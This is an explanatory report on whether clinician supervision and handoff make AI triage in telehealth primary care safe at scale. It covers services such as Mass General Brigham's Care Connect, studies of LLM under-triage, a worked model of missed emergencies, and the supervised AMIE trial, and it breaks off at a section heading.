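# Physician-supervised AI primary care: do clinician review and handoff make AI triage safe at scale?

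## What a supervised AI primary care service does and what would make it safe

Physician-supervised AI primary care is a form of telehealth. A patient describes a problem in an app, an AI system asks questions and proposes what the patient should do next, and clinicians check the AI's advice or take over the case. Some newer systems run on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and can hold a conversation and reason in writing. Several large American hospital groups now offer such a service, as do companies that sell to consumers, employers and health insurers.

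No triage method, human or automated, catches every serious illness, so some people with a heart attack or appendicitis will get advice to rest at home. Whether they still reach care in time depends on who reads the case, how quickly, and what happens once someone notices that the AI's advice was wrong.

### From first message to care

*Your Next Primary Care Doctor Could Be Online Only*, from KFF Health News, describes a Massachusetts woman, Tammy MacDonald, whose doctor died suddenly in August 2025. She was running out of blood pressure medication and wanted a follow-up appointment after a breast cancer scare. None of the ten practices she called near her home was taking new patients, though a few offered a first visit in a year and a half or two years. Mass General Brigham, the state's largest hospital chain, then sent her a letter with a link to Care Connect, a service launched that September.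 She chatted with an AI agent for about ten minutes, the software sent a summary to a primary care doctor, and she saw that doctor by video a day or two later. For common complaints, the AI also sends the doctor a suggested diagnosis and treatment plan. After the visit, the patient gets a follow-up plan and, if necessary, a prescription, an order for tests or a referral to a clinic.

Part of this work is triage, which means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from whom. In *AI Triage in Primary Care*, Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) point out that triage in primary care assigns a disposition rather than a diagnosis. The disposition is the patient's next step, such as self-care, a routine appointment, same-day care or an emergency department.

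A disposition can be less urgent than the patient needs, which is under-triage, or more urgent, which is over-triage. Mass General Brigham tells patients that Care Connect is not for belly pain, but also that its doctors treat upset stomach, nausea and diarrhoea. Someone with nausea and a vague ache around the navel could have a stomach bug or early appendicitis, and cannot tell which. If the AI proposes fluids and rest for a patient with appendicitis, it under-triages them. If it sends a patient with a stomach bug to an emergency department, it over-triages them. A system's sensitivity is the share of patients needing urgent care whom it identifies as such.

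Escalation happens when the AI or a fixed rule passes a case to a clinician. The handoff that follows transfers information and responsibility to a named clinician or team. If the handoff is not completed, the software has correctly flagged a patient but nobody is looking after them.

### When the clinician looks

Services that call themselves "supervised" can mean very different arrangements by it, and the difference lies mostly in when a clinician sees the case.

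Under live supervision, a clinician watches the conversation as it happens and can stop it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) used this arrangement for AMIE, an LLM-based system that held urgent care conversations by text with real patients of a primary care clinic. Each patient shared their screen over a secure video call while a remote physician, whose only task was safety, watched. This is a sensible way to run a trial, but it is expensive because a physician has to watch each conversation from start to finish.

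Review before release means that a clinician must approve the AI's advice before the patient receives it. Care Connect usually goes somewhat further, since the doctor who receives the AI's suggested plan also meets the patient. But the doctor is not always present. When MacDonald went online to book travel vaccinations, she dealt only with the chatbot before visiting the travel clinic.

In an escalation-only service, the AI answers on its own, and a clinician steps in only when the AI or a rule triggers a handoff or the patient asks for one. PatientGPT, which Hartford HealthCare and K Health (2026) launched in Connecticut as a limited beta, seems to work largely this way. It answers health questions with access to the patient's medical record, and the patient can choose to go on to a virtual visit. Clinicians can review summaries of the chats, but this does not commit them to doing so.

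In a retrospective audit, clinicians check all cases or a sample after the advice has gone out. This can reveal problems with a service, but usually too late to help the patient whose case is audited. Services normally combine audit with another safeguard. For example, Included Health, an American virtual care company, gave an AI assistant to half of its patients from June to August 2025. It combined continuous human quality review with a classifier that sorted conversations into standard, high-risk and emergency.

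Marketing language can blur these distinctions. Counsel Health's *The responsible use of AI in healthcare* says the company uses clinician supervision "on every patient interaction", but later describes supervision as "available for every interaction". The first phrase suggests live supervision or review before release, while the second fits an escalation-only service. The company reports that it resolves 96% of patient issues without escalation, so the safety of its advice in nearly all cases depends on which phrase is accurate.

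### How large the services are

In mid-December 2025, Care Connect had 12 physicians working remotely from around the United States, each seeing 40 to 50 patients a day. When MacDonald joined, she was one of about 15,000 Mass General Brigham patients without a primary care provider. The hospital group planned to open the service to every insured resident of Massachusetts and New Hampshire by February 2026. It now runs a similar service called *24/7 Virtual Care*, which uses the same telephone line and charges uninsured patients $130 a visit.

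The AI comes from K Health, a New York company that also provides the physicians for the virtual appointments, according to *Mass General Brigham's strategy is 'enabled by AI'* (Southwick, 2026). A press release from Atlantic Health names nine health systems that work with K Health, including the Mayo Clinic, Cedars-Sinai, Northwell Health and Penn Medicine. A tenth, Tampa General Hospital in Florida, expects to start in early 2027 with physicians from its own medical group (Shryock, 2026, *Health systems turn to AI-enabled virtual primary care to close access gaps*). In most of these arrangements, the AI collects the history and a physician then sees the patient. *Novant's virtual-first primary care model expands options for patients* (WHQR, 2026) quotes an executive as saying that physicians at Novant Health "already kind of have a head start".

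Counsel Health gives the AI a more prominent role. It divides the work among several AI agents, software components with one task each: one takes the history, one retrieves records and test results, one assesses whether the patient should go to an emergency room, and one assesses whether the patient needs a doctor. HIT Consultant reports that Counsel's infrastructure serves over 8 million people, which may well include everyone with access, not only those who have consulted it. On November 10, 2026, Oura, which makes a health-tracking ring, announced that it would buy the company for $625 million in cash. ChannelNews' *Oura Expands Beyond Smart Rings With US$625 Million AI Doctor Deal* (2026) reports that Oura has more than six million members and that the sale is expected to close before the end of the year.

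Oura and Counsel were already partners. Oura offers its members unlimited access to Counsel's AI and doctors for $159 a year, of which $76.50 goes to Counsel's medical group for physician visits. That sum seems too small to cover unlimited access to doctors unless the AI handles most conversations without one.

Alamoudi and colleagues report from health service data that patients in England submitted about 2.7 million online consultations to general practices in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025. These are requests for care through an online form or app, and not all of the systems behind them use AI. Rwanda's national service, babyl, delivered nearly 3.9 million AI-supported triage consultations between 2019 and 2023. That figure comes from a systematic review by largely the same researchers, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi,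 Gai and colleagues, 2026).

### Why organisations are building them

The main reason for these services is a shortage of doctors. About 17% of American adults have no primary care physician. CBS News cites state figures showing that 41% of Massachusetts residents reported difficulty getting care in 2023. In Florida, 66 of 67 counties have a primary care shortage in at least some areas. Primary care doctors earn roughly 30% to 50% less than specialists such as surgeons and cardiologists, and many describe full days of complex visits followed by evenings of paperwork. Ron Walls, Mass General Brigham's chief operating officer, told Becker's Hospital Review in *Can AI fix primary care?* that the aim was to improve access and relieve physician burnout.

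Cost also matters, but in different ways to different buyers. Counsel sells to health plans partly by promising fewer claims and clinical consultations. Mass General Brigham's chief information officer told Southwick that clinical uses of AI bring less financial return than administrative ones.

Some of the hospital group's own doctors are unconvinced. Michael Barnett, an internist there who is involved in a campaign to unionise its primary care physicians, called Care Connect a "band-aid for a broken system", and colleagues fear that it will gradually erode in-person care. They would prefer more of the $400 million the group has pledged to primary care over five years to be spent on hiring and paying staff. This dispute over what else the money could buy also bears on safety, because it affects what the AI service should be compared with.

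### What a safety case has to settle

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation have long written them. People writing one for an AI primary care service have to specify the patients covered, the harms they count, the comparator and the rate of harm they will accept, because otherwise almost any result can seem reassuring.

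According to Mass General Brigham's help pages, Care Connect is limited to adults, while 24/7 Virtual Care accepts children from the age of three. Evidence from adults is a poor guide to treating a feverish four-year-old, so extending a service to children requires new evidence. Clinicians also disagree about which conditions these services should handle. Steven Lin, chief of primary care at Stanford's medical school, told KFF Health News that the safest current use is for immediate problems such as rashes and urinary infections. K Health contends that its program is also safe for patients with complex chronic illness.

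The services tell patients with chest pain or trouble breathing to call an ambulance, but people with less obvious symptoms will still write to the chatbot because they do not know they are having an emergency. A safety case should include these patients, who have the most to lose. Good average results can also hide poor results for a particular group. Alamoudi and colleagues worry about patients whose language or culture affects how they describe their symptoms, and their systematic review found no study that had compared triage accuracy between social groups.

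Harm needs an equally firm definition. Under-triage is a useful measure, but it doesn't measure injury directly, and researchers define it differently. Rates in the systematic review's studies ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and the lowest came from a team that counted only missed urgent cases with potential for harm. None of the studies followed patients over time to see what happened to them.

Whether the service improves care also depends on what patients would otherwise get. MacDonald's realistic alternative was a wait of up to two years with her medication running out. Lin would rather such patients got this care than none, provided it is safe. But Southwick also reports that some Mass General Brigham patients who have a primary care doctor now use Care Connect regularly because it is more convenient. For them the comparison is with their own doctor, which is a much higher standard. The same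 service could plausibly be better than the alternative for the first group and worse for the second. Companies can also choose a comparison that makes them look good. Counsel claims to reduce emergency room visits by 24%, but that is relative to ordinary consumer AI tools, so it does not show how its patients would fare with a nurse line or a clinic.

The field has no agreed acceptable rate. The systematic review notes that a recent framework for evaluating AI in primary care found no agreed evidence thresholds for triage. The rate also varies greatly depending on the denominator used.

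### An invented service

Suppose a service handles 1,000,000 contacts a year, of which 1% are emergencies. Its AI escalates 95% of the emergencies (its sensitivity) and unnecessarily escalates 15% of the other contacts. These numbers are hypothetical, but the sensitivity and the rate of unnecessary escalation are within the wide ranges that the systematic review found for older, rule-based tools.

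| | Escalated | Not escalated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Other contacts | 148,500 | 841,500 | 990,000 |
| All contacts | 158,000 | 842,000 | 1,000,000 |

The AI misses 500 emergencies, which is one in twenty emergencies but only 0.05% of all contacts. Clinicians who receive the escalated cases will find about one true emergency in every 17, while those who review the other cases will find one in every 1,684.

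The service escalates about 433 contacts a day. Twelve physicians working at the pace of Care Connect's could see 480 to 600 patients a day if all of them worked every day, which would be just enough to cover the escalations. Reviewing the other 2,307 daily contacts would take another 46 to 58 physicians if each review took as long as a visit. Reading a summary is quicker than a visit, but the number of contacts would still put physicians under pressure to read fast or to read only a sample.

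The number of emergencies that do not get timely care is:

**E × [(1 − s)(1 − c × d) + s × h]**

*E* is the number of emergencies, here 10,000, and *s* is the AI's sensitivity, here 0.95. The first term in the square brackets covers the emergencies that the AI misses, a share of 1 − *s*. Clinicians review a share *c* of the cases that the AI did not escalate, and if they review a missed emergency, they catch it in time with probability *d*. A share 1 − *c* × *d* of the misses therefore go without timely care. The second term covers the emergencies that the AI recognises, where a share *h* of patients still do not get timely care, perhaps because the message sat in a queue, nobody could reach the patient, or the patient did not go.

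With the invented service's numbers, the formula becomes 500 × (1 − *c* × *d*) + 9,500 × *h*. Review can prevent harm to at most 500 patients, while failures after escalation could harm up to 9,500. Each percentage point added to *c* × *d* protects 5 patients, and each percentage point added to *h* harms 95 more. If *h* were a little over 5%, failures after escalation would harm as many people as all of the AI's misses would without review.

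The type of supervision largely determines *c*. Under live supervision or review before release, *c* is 1, and the number of remaining misses depends on *d*. In an escalation-only service, *c* is 0, and all 500 misses remain. A retrospective audit can cover every case and still remove almost none of them, because *d* counts only the misses that a clinician catches in time.

The formula is a simplification. It assumes that missed emergencies are no more likely than other cases to be reviewed, so a service that sends its reviewers the riskiest conversations would do better than *c* implies. It also assumes that no falsely reassured patient goes to hospital anyway, although some will when they get worse. It leaves out people who needed same-day care and were told to wait two weeks. It also omits the 148,500 unnecessary escalations, which are likely to raise *h* because they join the same queue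 and take up the same clinicians' time as the 9,500 real emergencies.

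## How well AI triage performs before a clinician looks

The invented service's AI recognises 95% of emergencies. Published figures for real systems range from under 50% to 100%, partly because the systems differ and partly because researchers test them in very different ways.

### How a system reaches a disposition

The oldest method is a fixed decision tree. Clinicians write the questions in advance, each answer leads to the next question, and every path ends in a recommended level of care. Call handlers on NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent care, use software of this kind, and the public can use an NHS 111 symptom checker online. The same answers always lead to the same advice, so a clinician can trace a mistake to the branch that produced it. But a tree covers only the situations its writers foresaw. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage* compared the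 NHS 111 checker with ChatGPT and Gemini on a small set of written cases, which included only five emergencies, far too few to rank the methods. The checker missed one emergency, a sudden rise in pressure inside the eye, and recommended a call with a nurse. Both chatbots recognised all five but overstated the urgency of a kidney infection.

An LLM that reasons freely does not follow a decision tree. It generates advice from the patient's message, its training and the developer's instructions. It can respond to a complaint that nobody planned for, but its advice can change with the wording, and no fixed rule determines when it has asked enough questions. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) tested whether models ask for more information when they need it. They rebuilt 500 cases from medical dialogues and similar sources, revealed each case in stages, and scored what 11 models told the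 patient to do at each stage of a held-out set. When the right move was to ask for more information, models with a short instruction to be safe and action-oriented did so only 33.5% of the time. Mostly they recommended care too early. An LLM drafted the cases and classified the answers, with human checks, so the exact percentage is somewhat uncertain. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) describes a related problem in emergency department triage, where models focus on the patient's first complaint and make poor use of later information.

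A third design lets an LLM hold the conversation while a written protocol determines the disposition. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-agent self-triage system with medical flowcharts*, built such a chatbot at the University of California San Diego from 100 flowcharts in a 2011 family guide by the American Medical Association. The patient gives their age, sex and main concern. One AI agent finds the ten charts whose descriptions best match that concern and picks one. A second agent checks whether each answer is on topic, whether it means yes or no, and whether the patient sounded unsure. Only a clear yes or no moves the conversation to the next box in the flowchart. A third agent puts the questions into friendly language. If no chart fits, the chatbot tells the patient to seek medical attention.

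The team tested the chatbot on patients simulated by LLMs. It picked the right chart for 84.66% of 2,000 opening statements and handled 99.10% of 37,200 answers acceptably. Asking again when an answer was vague counted as acceptable. Becker's Hospital Review gives nearly the same figures for the version that appeared in *Nature Health* on April 23, 2026.

If a chart takes five answers and errors are independent, the chatbot has about an 81% chance (0.847 × 0.991⁵) of choosing the right chart and following it without error. Wrong charts often came from symptoms that occur together, such as chest pain and shortness of breath, and the chatbot cannot yet detect when it is using the wrong one. Some of these errors are probably harmless, since two neighbouring charts can end in the same advice. The researchers also used a small, cheap model, and a current one would probably choose better. They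 measured how faithfully the software follows a chart, but not whether the patient ended up with the right disposition. The design's clearest advantage is that a clinician can see the exact path that led to the advice.

### What studies of real patients have found

In a systematic review, Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of AI triage with real primary care patients, published from January 2015 to November 2025. Four studies qualified out of 2,209 database records and some further citations. All four tested rule-based tools or decision trees, so they provide little evidence about the LLM-based services now spreading.

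| Tool | Patients with a checked result | Compared with | "Safe" or matching triage | Under-triage | Over-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, online symptom checker | 877 | Nurse's assessment | 97.6% | 17.2% | 29% |
| Canada, waiting-room tablet | 581, of whom 300 in primary care | Physician's assessment | 85% in primary care | 2% of all 581 | 27% of emergency department patients |
| Netherlands, smartphone app | 126 | Telephone nurse's advice | 81% | 11% | 8% |
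| United States, COVID-19 tool | No single figure | Emergency visit within 48 hours | No figure | 2 of 16 emergency visits | No figure |

The Finnish row adds up to more than 100% because the team still counted many less urgent dispositions as safe. The checker chose exactly the same urgency as the nurse only 53.7% of the time, so it can look almost perfect when judged on safety but poor when judged on exact agreement.

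Pooling three of the studies gave a safe triage rate of 90.8% (95% confidence interval 31.9% to 99.5%) and an under-triage rate of 5% (roughly zero to 92%). Both intervals are too wide to be informative. With only three studies, the reviewers' method makes the interval more than twice its usual width, because three results are a poor guide to how much a fourth might differ. The results also differed far more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because each team defined safety in its own way. When the reviewers applied a common cut-off, professional care against self-care, the under-triage rate was 5.9% (0.8% to 32.6%). That interval is narrower but still too wide to support a decision about deployment. The reviewers call their pooled figures hypothesis-generating, which seems right.

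Using a nurse's or doctor's opinion as the standard can also hide errors they share with the tool and count the tool's correct decisions as mistakes. If an app and a nurse both tell someone with early appendicitis to rest at home, the study records agreement, even if the patient's appendix then bursts. If the app sends that patient to hospital and the nurse would not have, the study records over-triage. Disagreement also often does no harm. The Finnish team reviewed each of 21 critical assessments and found no case in which the tool had compromised safety.

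The American study avoided this problem by checking who went to an emergency department, but a patient's decision to go doesn't show whether the tool's advice was right. Of the patients whom the tool told to seek emergency care, 53% did not go within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, and others may have ignored good advice. A patient whom the tool wrongly told to stay at home, and who did so, would count as a success. The Canadian tool recognised all ten emergencies among its patients, but ten is a small sample, and a tool that catches only 70% of emergencies could do the same by chance.

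### The ChatGPT Health stress test

Most of the evidence on LLM triage comes from vignettes, short written cases for which physicians have agreed on an answer in advance. The best-known study is *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Mount Sinai in New York tested OpenAI's consumer health tool within days of its launch in January 2026.

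The study used 30 scenarios, each in two versions: one with only symptoms and history, and one that added findings such as blood tests or vital signs. It ran each of the 60 vignettes 16 times, varying the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had commented on the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as insurance, for a total of 960 responses. Three physicians assigned each vignette to one of four levels: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Half of the vignettes had a single right answer, and the other half had two acceptable neighbouring levels.

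ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), each time recommending a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. It over-triaged the patient in 64.8% of responses to complaints that needed only home care, but sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

The widely reported 51.6% miss rate comes from only four vignettes about two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood when the body lacks insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate set of textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. These results suggest that it recognised classic emergencies but failed on an illness that was still getting worse, so the 51.6% should not be read as its miss rate for all emergencies.

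The tool's explanations for the asthma case show how this happened. One noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted this because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Comments from friends and relatives also affected the tool's recommendations. Among the borderline vignettes, the disposition shifted in 13.3% of responses with such a comment and 3.3% of those without.

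Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a banner that directs people with suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. This inconsistency is a serious weakness in any service that relies on the banner to summon a clinician.

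OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the test's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The company also said that the tool is meant to ask follow-up questions over several turns and that only a limited number of users had access, according to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026). The objection is partly fair, because the test required a single-letter answer and ruled out clarifying questions. But Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that real patients describe their symptoms less clearly than a physician's vignette does, so performance in ordinary use is unlikely to be better.

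### What happened when others repeated the test

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the basic version of all 60 vignettes. With the original prompt, the models under-triaged the four emergency vignettes in 17% of responses. The rate rose to 50% when the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's language and let the models answer in prose, but was 21% when they sent the same rewritten message and required a single-letter answer.

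Every miss among the prose answers was advice that the scorers placed in the 24-to-48-hour category. The advice was typically to get seen that day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. Sixty percent of all prose answers made escalation depend on information the model did not have. The physician who audited a sample also doubted that the asthma patient needed an emergency department, so part of the headline figure reflects a disagreement among doctors.

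This weakens the original result as an estimate of how often people come to harm, but it doesn't show that the advice is safe. Conditional advice leaves the last step of triage to the patient, who may not have a glucose meter, misread it or fall asleep. In a supervised service, the software could wait for the reading and pass the case to a clinician if none arrives. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is one in which the models can ask questions and receive scripted answers.

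*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) examines why the misses occurred. A triage decision combines an estimate of how likely an emergency is with a judgement about how bad each kind of error would be. If missing an emergency is *R* times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the best policy is to refer whenever the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/(1 + *R*). This threshold is 50% when *R* is 1 and about 9% when *R* is 10. The researchers asked models for the probability and the recommendation in separate queries, then used the answers to infer the *R* each model was in effect applying.

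On the same vignettes, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Fable 5 caught 94% to 100% of the emergencies and wrongly referred 12% to 28% of the other cases. All the models ranked the cases well by risk, including GPT-5-mini, the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the under-triage came from a high, unstated threshold for referral.

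If they are right, a service can fix much of the problem by telling the model which errors matter more. But default thresholds varied widely between models and even between settings of the same model, so switching to a newer model could unintentionally change a service's rate of missed emergencies. These results also depend on the same four emergency vignettes, and OpenAI has not disclosed the instructions that ChatGPT Health ran on, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the original tool exactly.

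Newer models also seem to do better on other tests, though unevenly. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs in answers from GPT-5.5 Instant than from older models or other physicians, but it gives no triage rates. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested models on questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4 of 50 high-risk responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. A sensitivity of 95% is therefore plausible for a good current model given a clear account of the case, but a service could easily fall short.

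A service also cannot rely on the model to flag its own mistakes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 missed emergencies, and the chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23.

### What the public gets out of a capable model

In all of these tests, the model received a tidy description of the case. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when an ordinary person has to supply that description. The Oxford-led team asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants chose one of five dispositions, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The team randomly assigned them to one of three LLMs (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use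 whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a disposition and worse at naming relevant conditions.

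The transcripts show that information was lost both when people described their symptoms and when they chose which of the models' suggestions to believe. Models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, compared with about 95% when they had the full text. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something important, and the person mentioned further symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct ones. Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar terms, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

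The trial used models from 2024, so its exact figures are probably out of date, and its participants were not actually ill. Unlike a bare chatbot, a supervised service interviews the patient deliberately and can give one clear instruction instead of a list of possibilities. This should reduce the second loss more than the first, because neither the AI nor a clinician reading the summary will know that a headache came on within a second if the patient never mentions it.

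The formula therefore has to use the AI's sensitivity with real users. Suppose the invented service's AI recognises 95% of emergencies when it has the decisive facts, but one emergency patient in ten never provides them and the AI misses all of those cases. Its sensitivity falls to 85.5%, and missed emergencies rise from 500 to 1,450.

Bean and colleagues also repeated the experiment with LLMs playing the patients. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time, well above the rate for human participants, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would struggle with. That is a reason to be wary of the San Diego chatbot's figures, which come entirely from simulated patients.

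### How often human triage goes wrong

Nurses already triage patients by telephone, and they seem to do it well when assessed on real calls. In a Danish study, *Safety, efficiency and health-related quality of telephone triage*, 24 physicians assessed recordings of 1,294 out-of-hours calls. They found clinically relevant under-triage in 3.7% of the calls nurses handled with decision software and in 7.3% of the calls general practitioners handled. Other studies report worse results. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* describes one in which triage nurses underestimated the urgency for 19% of patients.

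Results are much worse in tests with simulated patients. For *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained callers telephoned 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres with scripted problems, and none of the centres noticed that the calls were simulated. Staff reached the appropriate outcome in 58% of the calls and underestimated the urgency in 41%. On average, they asked only 21% of the questions that the agreed standard required.

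The gap exists because most real callers are not seriously ill, so even careless triage usually turns out fine, whereas the Dutch researchers wrote their cases so that one answer would change the correct outcome. *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care* also cites a systematic review in which telephone triage was safe for 97% of all patients, 89% of those with high urgency and 46% of high-risk groups. By the first measure, the invented service's AI is safe in 99.95% of contacts, but telling all 1,000,000 people to stay at home would still score 99%.

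*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care* (Sexton, Grimley and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with real outcomes, linked 98,946 NHS 111 calls to hospital records. Call handlers without medical training first triaged each patient using software, and then a clinician, usually a nurse, called back and triaged the patient again. Among patients who went to an emergency department within 24 hours, the call handlers had judged that 93.5% needed care within six hours, while the clinicians had judged that 80.4% did. But the call handlers also raised many false alarms. Only about 21% of the patients they wanted seen within two hours went to an emergency department, compared with 46% of those the clinicians wanted seen that quickly.

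The clinicians' review also did some harm. Of the 3,003 patients whom emergency department staff put in their two most urgent categories, the call handlers had assigned 159 to same-day care or something less urgent. After the clinicians' review, the number was 493. This comparison probably makes the call handlers look better than they were, because the data include only patients whom they had already passed on as needing urgent care. Even so, it shows that a reviewer can wrongly downgrade a correct warning as well as catch a missed one. In the formula, wrongly downgraded patients belong in *h*, the share of recognised emergencies that still do not get timely care. The odds of possible under-triage also differed by a factor of about 16 across the middle 95% of clinicians.

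None of these studies tested nurses and a current LLM on the same callers, so it would be misleading to compare a chatbot's 8% on written cases with nurses' 41% with scripted callers or 3.7% with real ones. The human figures do show that nurses also make errors, so AI triage should not be judged against a standard of perfection.

### Why most escalations are false alarms

Of the 158,000 cases that the invented service's AI escalates in a year, only about 6% are emergencies.

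Nothing is wrong with the AI here. The figure is low because emergencies are rare, and it depends on the base rate, the share of all cases that are emergencies:

**share of escalations that are emergencies = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)]**

Here *s* is again the sensitivity, *p* is the base rate and *f* is the share of other contacts that the AI escalates unnecessarily. Test sets usually contain many more emergencies than a real service would see. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, for instance, half of the 50 vignettes needed an emergency department immediately. The same AI, with *s* at 95% and *f* at 15%, would look very different in each setting:

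| Base rate of emergencies | Share of escalations that are emergencies |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in the urology vignettes | 86% |
| 11%, as in the main test by Yamin and colleagues | 44% |
| 1%, as in the invented service | 6% |

With nearly 16 false alarms for every real emergency, escalating is worthwhile only if missing an emergency is at least about 16 times as bad as an unnecessary escalation. Most people would readily agree that it is when the unnecessary escalation takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but less readily when it delays another patient's emergency care.

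Making the AI more cautious quickly increases unnecessary escalations. This example treats the two ends of the range that Yamin and colleagues found as two settings of one system, which is a simplification. At the first setting, the AI catches 94% of emergencies and escalates 12% of other contacts. At the second, it catches all emergencies and escalates 28% of other contacts. The second setting would let the invented service catch 600 more emergencies but add 158,400 unnecessary escalations, or 264 for each additional emergency caught. Daily escalations would rise from about 351 to 787, well above the 480 to 600 patients that twelve physicians could see in a day at Care Connect's pace.

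## What trials of clinician-supervised AI consultations found

An AI's error rate alone does not predict how a supervised service will perform, because a clinician may catch a mistake, approve it, or overrule correct advice, as some clinicians did when they rechecked NHS 111 calls. Only a few studies have tested an AI and its supervisors together, and they differ mainly in how closely the clinician monitored the AI.

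### A physician watching every conversation

The trial of AMIE, Google's conversational system, had the closest supervision. It ran at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston from April to November 2025. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* appeared as a preprint in March 2026, and *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026) announced the peer-reviewed version that October. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment at the hospital's primary care practice chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE took a history, summarised it so that the patient could correct it, and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The appointment went ahead as planned, and the researchers sent the physician a transcript and a summary.

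Seven internists shared the work of watching the chats. They had instructions to interrupt if any of four things happened:

- The supervisor had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else.
- The patient showed significant emotional distress related to the AI.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to stop.

After each chat, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same video call to answer questions and correct any errors.

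Of the 114 patients who started a chat, 100 finished it and 98 also attended their appointment. None of those 98 conversations met a stop criterion. TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, which summarises the published version, reports that supervisors flagged one hallucination (a false statement the AI made up) and provided clinical clarification in five cases. Digital Trends' *A clinical study with Google’s special chatbot shows a strong future* describes the five as conversations in which supervisors added missing clinical information. These corrections involved at most six conversations, which is also the figure in Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

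The preprint counted only three such remarks and describes each one. One supervisor asked about further symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was upcoming. Two of the three remarks concerned emergencies, even though the clinic had already judged that the patients in this group did not need emergency care.

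Clinic staff had screened out emergencies before anyone met AMIE, so the trial could not test whether AMIE recognises emergencies or whether a supervisor would notice if it missed one. The researchers also excluded pregnant patients and people with mental health complaints. At the invented service's rate of 1%, even 98 unscreened patients would include only about one emergency, and screening brings the expected number close to zero. A rate of serious error high enough to matter in a large service could still produce zero stops among 98 people.

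Two of the 114 patients also passed the screening with complaints that should have excluded them, one related to pregnancy and one to mental health. Both complaints emerged during the chat, and in both cases the reason for the visit on the patient's chart differed from what the patient wanted to discuss. A service that uses the stated reason for contact to keep out unsuitable patients will face the same problem.

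Supervision required patients to share their screen from a laptop or desktop computer, so people who had only a phone could not take part. More than half of the practice's urgent visits during the trial were by people over 60, but only 39% of the participants gave their age as 50 or older. The participants also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have made them less likely to argue with the chatbot or confront it with claims from the internet.

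If each chat in the hypothetical service lasted ten minutes, about as long as MacDonald's chat with Care Connect, physicians would spend about 167,000 hours a year watching them all. That is full-time work for about 93 physicians, not counting the conversations afterwards.

Supervisors watching a chat also cannot see all its effects. One clinician reported that a patient's anxiety seemed to have increased after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possible diagnosis, according to TechTarget. Emotional distress was grounds for stopping a chat, but no supervisor had stopped one for that reason. The patient may have hidden the worry or started worrying only after supervision ended.

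### How good AMIE's diagnoses and plans were

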